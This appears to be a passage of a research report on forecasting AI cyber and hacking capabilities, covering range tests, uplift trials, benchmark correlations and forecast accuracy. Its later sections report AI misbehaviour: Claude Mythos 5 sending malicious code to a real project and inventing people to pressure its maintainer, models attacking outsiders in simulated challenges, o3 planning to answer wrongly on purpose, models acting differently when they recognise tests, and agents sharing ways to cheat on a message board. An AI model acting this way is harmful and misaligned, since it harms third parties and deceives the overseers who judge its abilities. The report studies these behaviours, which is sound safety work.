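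AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route, and expected it to last. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models' results differ only in time and cost. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

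AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", but it applies to a particular kind of network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the test conditions. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access, and AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards.

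A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The runs therefore show that the models could get from a foothold to the final goal, but they are weaker evidence that the models could have gained that foothold themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured how much a defender changes the result of an attack. They ran an attacking AI agent on simulated networks, first alone and then against a defending agent that could fix weaknesses and respond during the attack. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when alone and none against the best defence. On a military-style network, it took over all 16 machines when alone and none when defended against. On a company-style network, it still got in despite the defender,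 but it progressed about three times more slowly and took over 45% fewer machines.

The results also depended on which model defended. On the company-style network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one had, but then locked itself out. The attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. On the two simpler networks, the small model defended as well as the large one but captured no flags when the researchers had it attack, so a model evidently doesn't need to be good at offense to be good at defense.

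Several of these researchers work for companies that sell security products, and in one set-up the defender had full control of every machine from the start, which many real security teams don't have. The exact numbers may not carry over to real networks, but the results show that the success rate can be 100% on an undefended range and 0% on the same range once someone is defending it. Anyone predicting that a model "can break into a company network" therefore has to specify who is defending the network.

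### People working with models

Human uplift trials for cyber have changed a lot in two years. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early one at Meta, in which 31 offensive security experts and 31 technical non-experts attempted hacking challenges. They worked for one hour with only a search engine, then for another hour with Llama 3 405b as well. Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

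RAND ran a larger randomized trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants, to study attackers below expert level (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND later gave the trial's capture-the-flag challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only when programs froze. Novices, and even fairly technical people, had been unable to solve some of these challenges with the chatbots of 2025.

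When an agent can do nearly all the work, a novice's uplift is almost the same as the agent's own score. The trial's participants had chatbots that gave advice, so its results may already be weak evidence of what a novice could do with an agent.

But the person still mattered on a harder, more open-ended task. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 participants and matched them in pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. One person in each pair could use an AI agent based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to find as many security problems as possible in the same practice network.

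People with the agent found more real problems on more machines, and more of these people reached the internal network. When the researchers ran the same agent by itself, it did not get into any internal machines. They appear to have run it only once, and it was not a leading model. Still, this is the reverse of the biology results, in which models alone often did better than the novices using them. The participants may explain the difference, because they could redirect the agent when it pursued the wrong thing.

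The best individual score came from someone working without the agent. Participants with the agent strayed much more often into systems they weren't authorised to test, which is a serious fault in a penetration tester but wouldn't matter to a criminal.

Developers sometimes use a poor test result as *rule-out evidence*, meaning evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer who used the agent's solo failure this way would have correctly ruled out autonomous intrusion but wrongly ruled out uplift.

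### Do the tests rank models alike?

Testers have tried both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of task, so comparing the two is a useful way to check whether these abilities rise and fall together. The last row of this table comes from AISI and the others from Irregular.

| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Short network-attack tasks** | 94% | 100% |
| **Short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws** | 85% | 100% |
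| **Short tasks on evading detection** | 51% | 52% |
| **Real software and hardware** | 15% | 38% |
| **Multi-stage scenarios** | 27% | 59% |
| **Zero Energy, completed runs** | 0% | 100% |

Astra does better than Sol in every row, but the tests give very different impressions of how good each model is. Sol scored 94% on short network tasks, yet it completed only about a quarter of the multi-stage scenarios and never solved Zero Energy, so the first score alone could have misled someone predicting how well it would carry out whole attacks. The figures could still be consistent, because a model with a 94% chance of success at each step would complete a chain of about 21 independent steps 27% of the time.

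How much Astra improved also depends on the test. It didn't get meaningfully better at evading detection. That hardly mattered on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching for intruders, but on a network with an alert security team, evading detection might matter more than any other ability tested.

Booz Allen's index scores 18 models separately on finding flaws and on progress through an intrusion. The correlation between the two scores is 0.87, but this is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks, because it depends heavily on the models at the extremes. Claude Mythos leads both lists by a wide margin, and eight models score zero on finding flaws. Among the other nine, the correlation is only about 0.3. For example, Muse Spark 1.1 comes second at intrusions but ninth at finding flaws, while Kimi K3 comes fourth at finding flaws and eighth at intrusions. Some of the drop is expected,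 because correlations usually fall when the models are closer in ability.

The number of models that can complete an intrusion also depends on what counts as completing one. Booz Allen reports that four of the 18 models gained full control of the network, but that only one, Claude Mythos, can carry out the whole attack. Mythos was the only model to succeed without first being given a stolen login.

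Software can also change the ranking. Booz Allen tested the models without any *harness*, the software that connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from mistakes. The only Claude Sonnet model in the index scored 13 overall, compared with 80 for Claude Mythos. With an attack harness, Sonnet rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* is understandably sceptical of an index that a harness can change so easily, and notes that the report argues for what Booz Allen sells. But if the harness result holds up, part of what people call a model's cyber ability comes from the software around it, which anyone can improve after the model's release.

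### Is a capture-the-flag score necessary evidence?

A common view is that success at capture-the-flag challenges is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a serious cyber threat. Yu and colleagues explain that it isn't sufficient because solvers are told what to look for and get confirmation when they find it, whereas someone attacking a real network has to decide which of many leads to follow and when to give up on one. Sol's results fit this explanation well.

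The "necessary" half of the claim is weaker than it sounds. Yu's agent couldn't get into the internal network alone, but it still helped people get in. A model can also fail challenges because it refuses, or because the testers gave it too few tokens. If the testers tried hard to get a high score, a low one is some evidence that the model can't carry out attacks on its own, but it doesn't rule out that the model could help human attackers.

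One reply is that capture-the-flag challenges are no longer the best evidence, because newer tests use real software or have no planted route. This seems right for finding flaws, where the task in the test is now almost the same as the ability it is supposed to measure. Astra, for example, found a real flaw in the latest release of a widely used database, of the kind a criminal might find.

The reply is less convincing for whole attacks, since testers can put real software in an artificial setting. Astra also built a working exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off a layer of protection that ordinary users have. With that layer on, a complete attack would have needed a second flaw. Irregular concluded that Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

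Scores from tests on real software are also hard to forecast, because software makers fix the flaws that testers report and the same product may be a harder target next year. Irregular avoided this problem by comparing Sol and Astra on the same snapshot of the benchmark, but a forecaster predicting next year's score would have to specify which version of the software counts.

### Have attacks followed the scores?

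Cyber should be the easiest of the three areas in which to check predictions against events, because network intrusions are common and often leave logs that investigators can study. There are also fewer obstacles between ability and harm. CSIS points out that cyber operations take place entirely online, and that developers train models heavily on code, partly because it is easy to check whether code works.

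The best-known case is the largely automated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. People still chose the targets, and Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

A forecaster who waited for a model to complete a range would have been too late to predict the 2025 campaign. No model completed The Last Ones, a small and undefended network that is the easier kind of range, until Mythos Preview did so in 2026. Serious use came months earlier because the attackers didn't need a model that could finish the job alone.

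More cases followed in 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. Booz Allen mentions reports from August that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country. These cases show that such attacks happen, but not whether attacks in general have become more common or more damaging.

Tokenfeed's *AI is now doing the hard part of hacking for you* summarises the closest thing to trend data, an Anthropic study of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware. The share of attackers that Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in six months.

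We would expect the share of higher-risk accounts to rise if better models were enabling more serious attacks, but it can also rise without any increase in the number of serious attackers. Suppose Anthropic first bans 100 accounts, 33 of them higher-risk, and later bans 59, again with 33 higher-risk. The share rises from 33% to 56%. Low-skilled attackers might have moved to other companies' models, or Anthropic might have become better at detecting the serious ones. The study also covers only people Anthropic caught.

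So rising scores have come with more ambitious uses of AI, but, as Bengio and colleagues also found, it is much less clear that they have come with more damage. Part of the difficulty is that victims don't report every breach, and some never notice one. The number on record is roughly:

recorded breaches = attempts × chance of success × share that victims detect and report

AI can change the number of attempted attacks, the share that succeed, and the share of successful attacks that victims report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed, and victims report 30% of the successes. That gives 100 breaches, 30 of them recorded. AI then lets attackers double their attempts, while defenders use it to halve the success rate. Defenders also use it to notice more breaches, so victims now report 40%. There are still 100 breaches, but 40 are recorded. Someone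 comparing the records with test scores would wrongly conclude that better models had caused a third more breaches.

The error can also go the other way. If models help attackers stay hidden, victims may report a smaller share of breaches, so breaches could increase without a rise in the recorded number. Astra's flat score for evading detection gives no sign of this so far, but it is one result from one tester.

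Defenders have started using AI too. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud system, and found and fixed several. RAND notes that tests of offense alone leave out this help to defenders. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, a forecast of models' offensive ability could be correct without helping us predict whether breaches will increase.

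Any increase in attacks may also come well after the tests. AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards, but Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Most attackers therefore have to get around the safeguards, use older models, or wait for models with public weights, which lag by some months. If the abilities measured today do lead to more attacks, the increase may not show up until well into next year, giving defenders longer to prepare.

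In December, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that reviewed Zero Energy's design, responded to rising capabilities with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency isn't waiting for the statistics and has told organisations to reassess their resilience now. If enough of them do, there may be fewer successful attacks than the scores suggested, and a forecast of harm could turn out too high because people acted on it.

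## How well can scores on these tests be forecast?

A test score is the easiest of the four kinds of target to forecast. The result is usually known within a year or two, and nobody has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help or which model an attacker used. If forecasters predicted test scores badly, there would be little reason to trust their predictions about use or harm.

Forecasts of these scores have been fairly accurate, with some large errors. The usual method treats a model's scores as signs of one general ability, so how well it works is also evidence about whether "biology", "cyber" and "autonomy" scores measure different things.

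### From general ability to a score

Most statistical forecasts have three steps. The forecaster takes models' results on many benchmarks and estimates one number for each model, its general ability θ (theta). Next, the forecaster projects θ into the future, using either release dates or the computing power that goes into training. The last step converts the projected θ into an expected score on a particular test:

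score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and b is the test's difficulty, measured on the same scale as θ. A model whose ability equals b scores 50%. The slope, a, measures how sharply scores rise around that point. The curve is S-shaped, with scores staying near zero when ability is far below b, rising quickly as ability nears and passes b, and levelling off near 100%.

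Suppose that a = 1 and that a forecaster expects next year's best model to have an ability of θ = 3. On a test with b = 3, the expected score is 50%. If θ turns out to be 2 or 4, the score will be 27% or 73%. On a much easier test, with b = −1, the expected score is 98%, and the same error in θ would change it only to 95% or 99%, so hardly anyone would notice the error.

Choosing a better test doesn't solve this, because a test reveals the most about a model when its score is hardest to forecast. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard measure of how much a question reveals about a model's ability, θ. The measure is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The expected score changes with θ at a rate of aP(1 − P). Both quantities are close to zero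 when P is near 0% or 100% and largest when P is 50%, so that is where an error in estimating θ changes the forecast most.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted this kind of curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had been tested on every benchmark, but those tested on two showed how much harder one was than the other, which made it possible to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The method used no information about dates, yet the estimated ability (θ) of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It is reasonable to project θ only because the trend is roughly straight.

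The method works less well for new tests. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the data show that b is high but not how high, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so an error in b changes the forecast as much as an equal error in θ. New, difficult tests are often the ones people most want forecasts for.

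Forecasters also have little choice about how to project θ. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked the public record for 62 AI systems. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a time horizon from METR, and none of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. Most forecasters therefore use release dates, which assumes that whatever has been driving progress will continue at the same pace.

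### How past forecasts did

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024), an early study of about 100 public models, showed that simpler tests could predict how well models like GPT-4 would do as agents. This is useful because agent tests are slow and expensive. But predicting a score for a model that already has scores on other tests is easier than predicting one for a model that doesn't exist yet.

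In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) hid models' scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from other information. For four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, models' average scores on the remaining tests accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Release timing and scale, the sort of information a forecaster has about next year's models, accounted for only 46%.

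Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted each method to older models, used it to predict the scores of newer ones, and repeated this as they added later models, using 38 models in all. The best method projected a general score from release dates and then converted it into a test score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Predicting the test score directly from the release date gave an error of about 12.5 points. Some of the periods they predicted were only two months long, so a forecast made a year ahead would probably have larger errors.

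In February 2025, they forecast results on three agent tests for January 2026. The survey that Epoch AI later reviewed asked about the same tests, and 421 people answered it around the same time. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the best results at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Test | Best score at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
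|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems)** | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| **Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges)** | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| **RE-Bench (AI research engineering)** | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues assumed in their first two forecasts that testers work hard to get a good score. For RE-Bench, they had data only from tests where little effort was made to raise the score, and they warned that their forecast might be too low. Both groups' forecasts were 6 or 7 points too high on software and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench, the only one of the three tests that directly measures a dangerous capability.

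Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when the best score on Cybench would reach 90%. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The test conditions may have differed, but if the scores are comparable, the result came two months before the interval began. For RE-Bench, their interval for when AI would match the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That included the right answer, but a range of nearly eight years would be of little use to anyone planning safeguards.

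Epoch AI found that one reason the survey's Cybench forecast was wrong was that some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. They thought such scores would attract scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's risk levels, with more mixed results. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cyber level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy level would do the same, and both did. But the median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rising from medium to high, which also happened. Nobody could score the persuasion question because OpenAI dropped the category during the year. One surprise doesn't show that a 30% forecast was wrong, and that outcome depended partly on how OpenAI judged its own models.

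### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic.

Some forecasts were far too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting that it would reach six hours by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected three hours, which AI reached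 in April.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In the formula with a = 1, going from 2% to 4% takes a gain of 0.71 in θ, close to the 0.81 needed to go from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point gain, takes only 0.20.

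Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the starting score. The best score was 2% at the time of the survey and 41% at the end of 2025. A forecaster who assumed that θ would keep rising at that rate would have predicted about 90% for September 2026, very close to the real result. But OpenAI's o3 had raised the record to 24% soon after the survey opened, and the same calculation starting from 24% gives only about 55%. Both starting points are defensible, so even a forecaster with the right curve could have been nearly 40 points too low.

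Todd's review covers one period of fast progress, and many of the forecasts were wrong for the same reason. A dozen forecasts that all wrongly assume a faster trend won't last should count as closer to one error than to twelve. The tests above also don't measure biology or replication. The review is good evidence that forecasters underestimated general progress, but not that they will always do so.

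Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. So raising every forecast a little wouldn't reliably correct the errors.

A better lesson might be that forecasters should give wider ranges. Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question.

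### One general ability or several?

These methods work as well as they do because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. That correlation also makes it unclear whether a biology score measures anything specific to biology.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared the overall ability of an earlier generation of chat models, measured with 12 general benchmarks, with the models' scores on written tests of hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. (Their table gives these as negative numbers because it counts knowing less as safer.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission exams that are supposed to measure much the same thing. They warn about the *jangle fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that two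 things are different because their names are.

Later data from a wider set of tests are similar. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so category makes only a small difference.

The correlations that Ren and colleagues found imply that scores on different cyber tests should correlate strongly even if there is no separate cyber ability. If two cyber tests each correlate at 0.86 with general ability, they should correlate with each other at about 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, even if they have nothing else in common. Only a higher correlation would be evidence that they share something specific to cyber. By the same reasoning, biology and cyber scores should correlate at about 0.75 just because better models do better on both.

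High correlations between scores on different subjects mean that the tests have poor discriminant validity. The correlations make forecasting easier, because a developer can use cheap tests to anticipate the results of expensive ones. But predicting that the next model will score higher on cyber tests would then mean little more than predicting that it will be better overall.

These correlations probably overstate how well scores can be forecast, though, because correlations tend to be weaker among models of similar ability, as they were in Booz Allen's index. Ren and colleagues compared models of very different sizes, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a similar warning about comparing models released years apart.

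Zhu tried to remove the effect of time using *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. With three such factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. After Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, that share fell to 59.6%. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true share may not have fallen at all, but it fits the idea that part of "general ability" is just newer models being better.

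Factor analysis doesn't settle how many abilities there are, either. Zhu describes one earlier study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60 models. The number depends partly on the rule researchers use to decide when to stop adding factors. In Zhu's own analysis, the rule chosen in advance found only one factor, yet using several factors predicted hidden scores slightly better than a single average did. That advantage disappeared with some prediction methods, so it is fairly weak evidence for several abilities.

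### Uneven profiles

Some of the differences that a single number leaves out are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their general ability predicted, and lower on a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the main pattern that remains after accounting for general ability "Claudiness". One plausible reason is that companies train their models for different things.

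The dangerous-capability tests themselves have produced some larger exceptions. On Palisade's first practice server, the small Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies more often than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol nearly disappeared when the task was evading detection. A forecaster who knew only the models' general ability would probably have got both comparisons wrong.

This may be because most of the correlation studies use tests that models can take from start to finish in a standard format. None appears to include an uplift trial or a complete replication chain. Those outcomes also depend on factors such as handovers between agents and the questions a novice asks, so general ability may predict them less well.

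The evidence so far suggests that scores on written tests of biology and cyber knowledge mostly track general ability when we compare models across several years. The subject of a test matters more when we compare models of similar ability, or when the test uses whole tasks instead of exam questions. So a general index of ability is a sensible way to forecast what the best models will score in two years, but a developer deciding which safeguards a particular model needs still has to run the specific tests.

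Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks of how safely models behave, most of which measure whether models refuse harmful requests. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models' scores, while three factors together explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

### Why a score can change when the model doesn't

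The formula assumes that a model's score depends only on its ability. In practice, the score also depends on how people run the test, and sometimes on how the model responds to being tested.

Elicitation can affect a model's score as much as a year of progress. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple software, while the best public set-up with the same model scored 62.2%. In the formula, with a = 1, that is a gain of 1.2 in θ. The record on the test rose by the same amount between the survey, when it was 55%, and the end of 2025, when it was 80.9%. A forecast that doesn't specify how much effort testers will put into elicitation could therefore be off by about a year, even if it is right about the model.

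Refusals can have a similar effect. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the tasks in a cyber test but refuses a quarter of them. If testers count refusals as failures, the model scores 60%. If the next version has the same ability but refuses only 5%, it scores 76%, and anyone extending the trend would forecast rapid progress in hacking.

Mistakes in the test can also hide ability. Kirgis and colleagues describe a grading bug that made one model's score about 16% too low and over-strict marking that made another's 17% too low. In some evaluations, at least half of the failures came from errors in using tools. Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. Some coding agents looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix, and some web-browsing agents found the benchmark's dataset online. Models without internet access can't find the dataset this way, so blocking access could lower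 scores even as models improve.

A test can also change while keeping its name. Costa compared results for seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. If a forecaster extended the trend from the old version and checked it against results from the new one, some of the apparent progress would come from the change of test.

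*Saturation* is when scores get so close to the maximum that a test can no longer separate the best models. A saturated test's score is easy to forecast, as in the example where a large error in θ moved the score by only a few points, but the forecast is nearly useless. Epoch AI notes that tests with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly. By the formula, a score rises from 10% to 90% when θ increases by 4.4/a. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, that would take two years on a test with a = 4 and one year on a test with a = 8. Once a test saturates, testers have to replace it with a harder one whose difficulty nobody knows yet.

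The highest achievable score on a test may also be below 100%. Epoch AI reports that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are probably flawed, and that the models it had run had solved only 87% of all the problems between them. This limit may partly explain why many survey respondents, who expected scores to reach nearly 90%, were too optimistic.

Models increasingly recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues report, and may behave differently when they do. This is the hardest problem to account for in a forecast, because a trend based on models that tried their best can't predict the score of a model that holds back. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that a good result would lead to a penalty, so it should "intentionally answer incorrectly".

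Testers have some ways to detect models that hold back on a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, in some cases only on certain questions of a safety test. They then looked for answer patterns unlikely at any level of ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of the models that had changed their behaviour selectively, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The method is less useful if a model holds back evenly on every question, because the result looks like an honest score from a weaker model. The researchers could detect that by comparing the model with its own earlier results, but a new model has none. If a new model scores below the forecast, testers can't tell from the score alone whether progress has slowed or the model is holding back.

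## What do the tests leave out between ability and harm?

Even if a forecaster predicts a model's score exactly, and the score accurately measures what the model can do, harm still depends on who wants to cause it, what materials they can get, and which version of the model they use. Capability tests mostly leave these factors out on purpose. Testers assume bad intent, switch off filters and often provide the equipment, because a developer choosing safeguards needs to know how bad things could get. A forecaster who uses the same results to predict harm has to add the missing factors back, because omitting them can bias the forecast in either direction.

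### Who would try?

Very few of the people who could cause mass harm with biology seem to have tried. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make and release a harmful biological agent. If one in a thousand of them tried each year, there would be 30 attempts a year, and there have been nowhere near that many.

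The best-known group to attempt biological attacks is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had thousands of followers, plenty of money and several trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in the early 1990s, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which used the nerve agent sarin instead, killed 13 people and injured thousands.

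Aum had motivation and money but failed at biology, so some people conclude that it seems to have lacked ability, which AI might supply. Others draw the opposite lesson, because the cult put more effort into chemicals when its biological attempts failed, which suggests that groups choose whatever weapon they think they can manage. The number of people who want to use biology as a weapon may then depend partly on how easy it looks, so a forecaster can't assume that intent will stay the same as models improve.

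The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that one scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, a single insider with training and access carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which a wealthy cult had been unable to do.

With so few cases, we can infer little from the historical record about what would happen if many more people had the ability. Suppose that none of the 30,000 attempted a mass attack in the past ten years, which is 300,000 person-years without an attempt. Dividing three by that number, a common rule of thumb, gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the yearly chance that any one person tries. For 30,000 people, that limit is about one attempt every three years. If AI gave three million people the same ability, the limit would be 30 attempts a year. The true rate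 could also be so low that there would be no attempts, even with three million people.

This calculation assumes that newcomers would resemble the people who already have the skills, but they might not. Biologists spend years in training, among colleagues who may notice if something is wrong, and most have careers to lose. Someone who got the same ability from a chatbot would have no such training, colleagues or career.

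AI could also change who attempts an attack by making people overconfident. If would-be attackers are as overconfident as the novices in the in silico study, more of them may start projects they can't finish. Attempts would then rise faster than successes, and some of the failures would alert the police.

Assuming that everyone with the ability will use it makes a forecast far too high, but assuming that attempts will continue at the old rate may make it too low. Lack of intent limits cyberattacks much less, because attackers can make money and often face little risk of arrest. Many people already want to break into networks, so they would put a gain in ability to use sooner.

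### When the actor is the model

If a model takes a harmful action by itself, no person has to intend the harm. The important factor is then the model's inclination to take such actions, which Shevlane and colleagues called its propensity. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that a test of ability can accidentally reveal that inclination, and that a model's score is a poor guide to it.

That month, UK AISI ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

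Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports cases in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The remaining case came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The behaviour was partly due to the exercise itself, because AISI had misconfigured some tasks so that the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, and the instructions didn't rule out deceiving people. But similar behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

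*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this was by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target and some way to attack outsiders instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason for not trying that appeared in the models' reasoning.

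| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
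| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as OpenAI's models became more capable, but fell from 60% with Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0.3% with the next version, Mythos 5.1. Nobody could have predicted both patterns from the models' hacking ability alone.

The two models at 0% also refrained from attacking for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5's low rate therefore partly reflects its ability, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack more often. To measure inclination properly, testers need situations where the harmful action is easy.

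Asking a model whether an attack would be harmful doesn't reliably predict whether it will attack, either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in simulation, starting just before the attack. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier progress, and they added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people.

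Even so, Anthropic's later models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. They raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the simulated challenges. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real.

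The break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's incident, shows how much inclination depends on circumstances. OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, the exploit-building suite. In a later technical report, it said that no model had ever solved 198 of the suite's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the suite but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways to cheat. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

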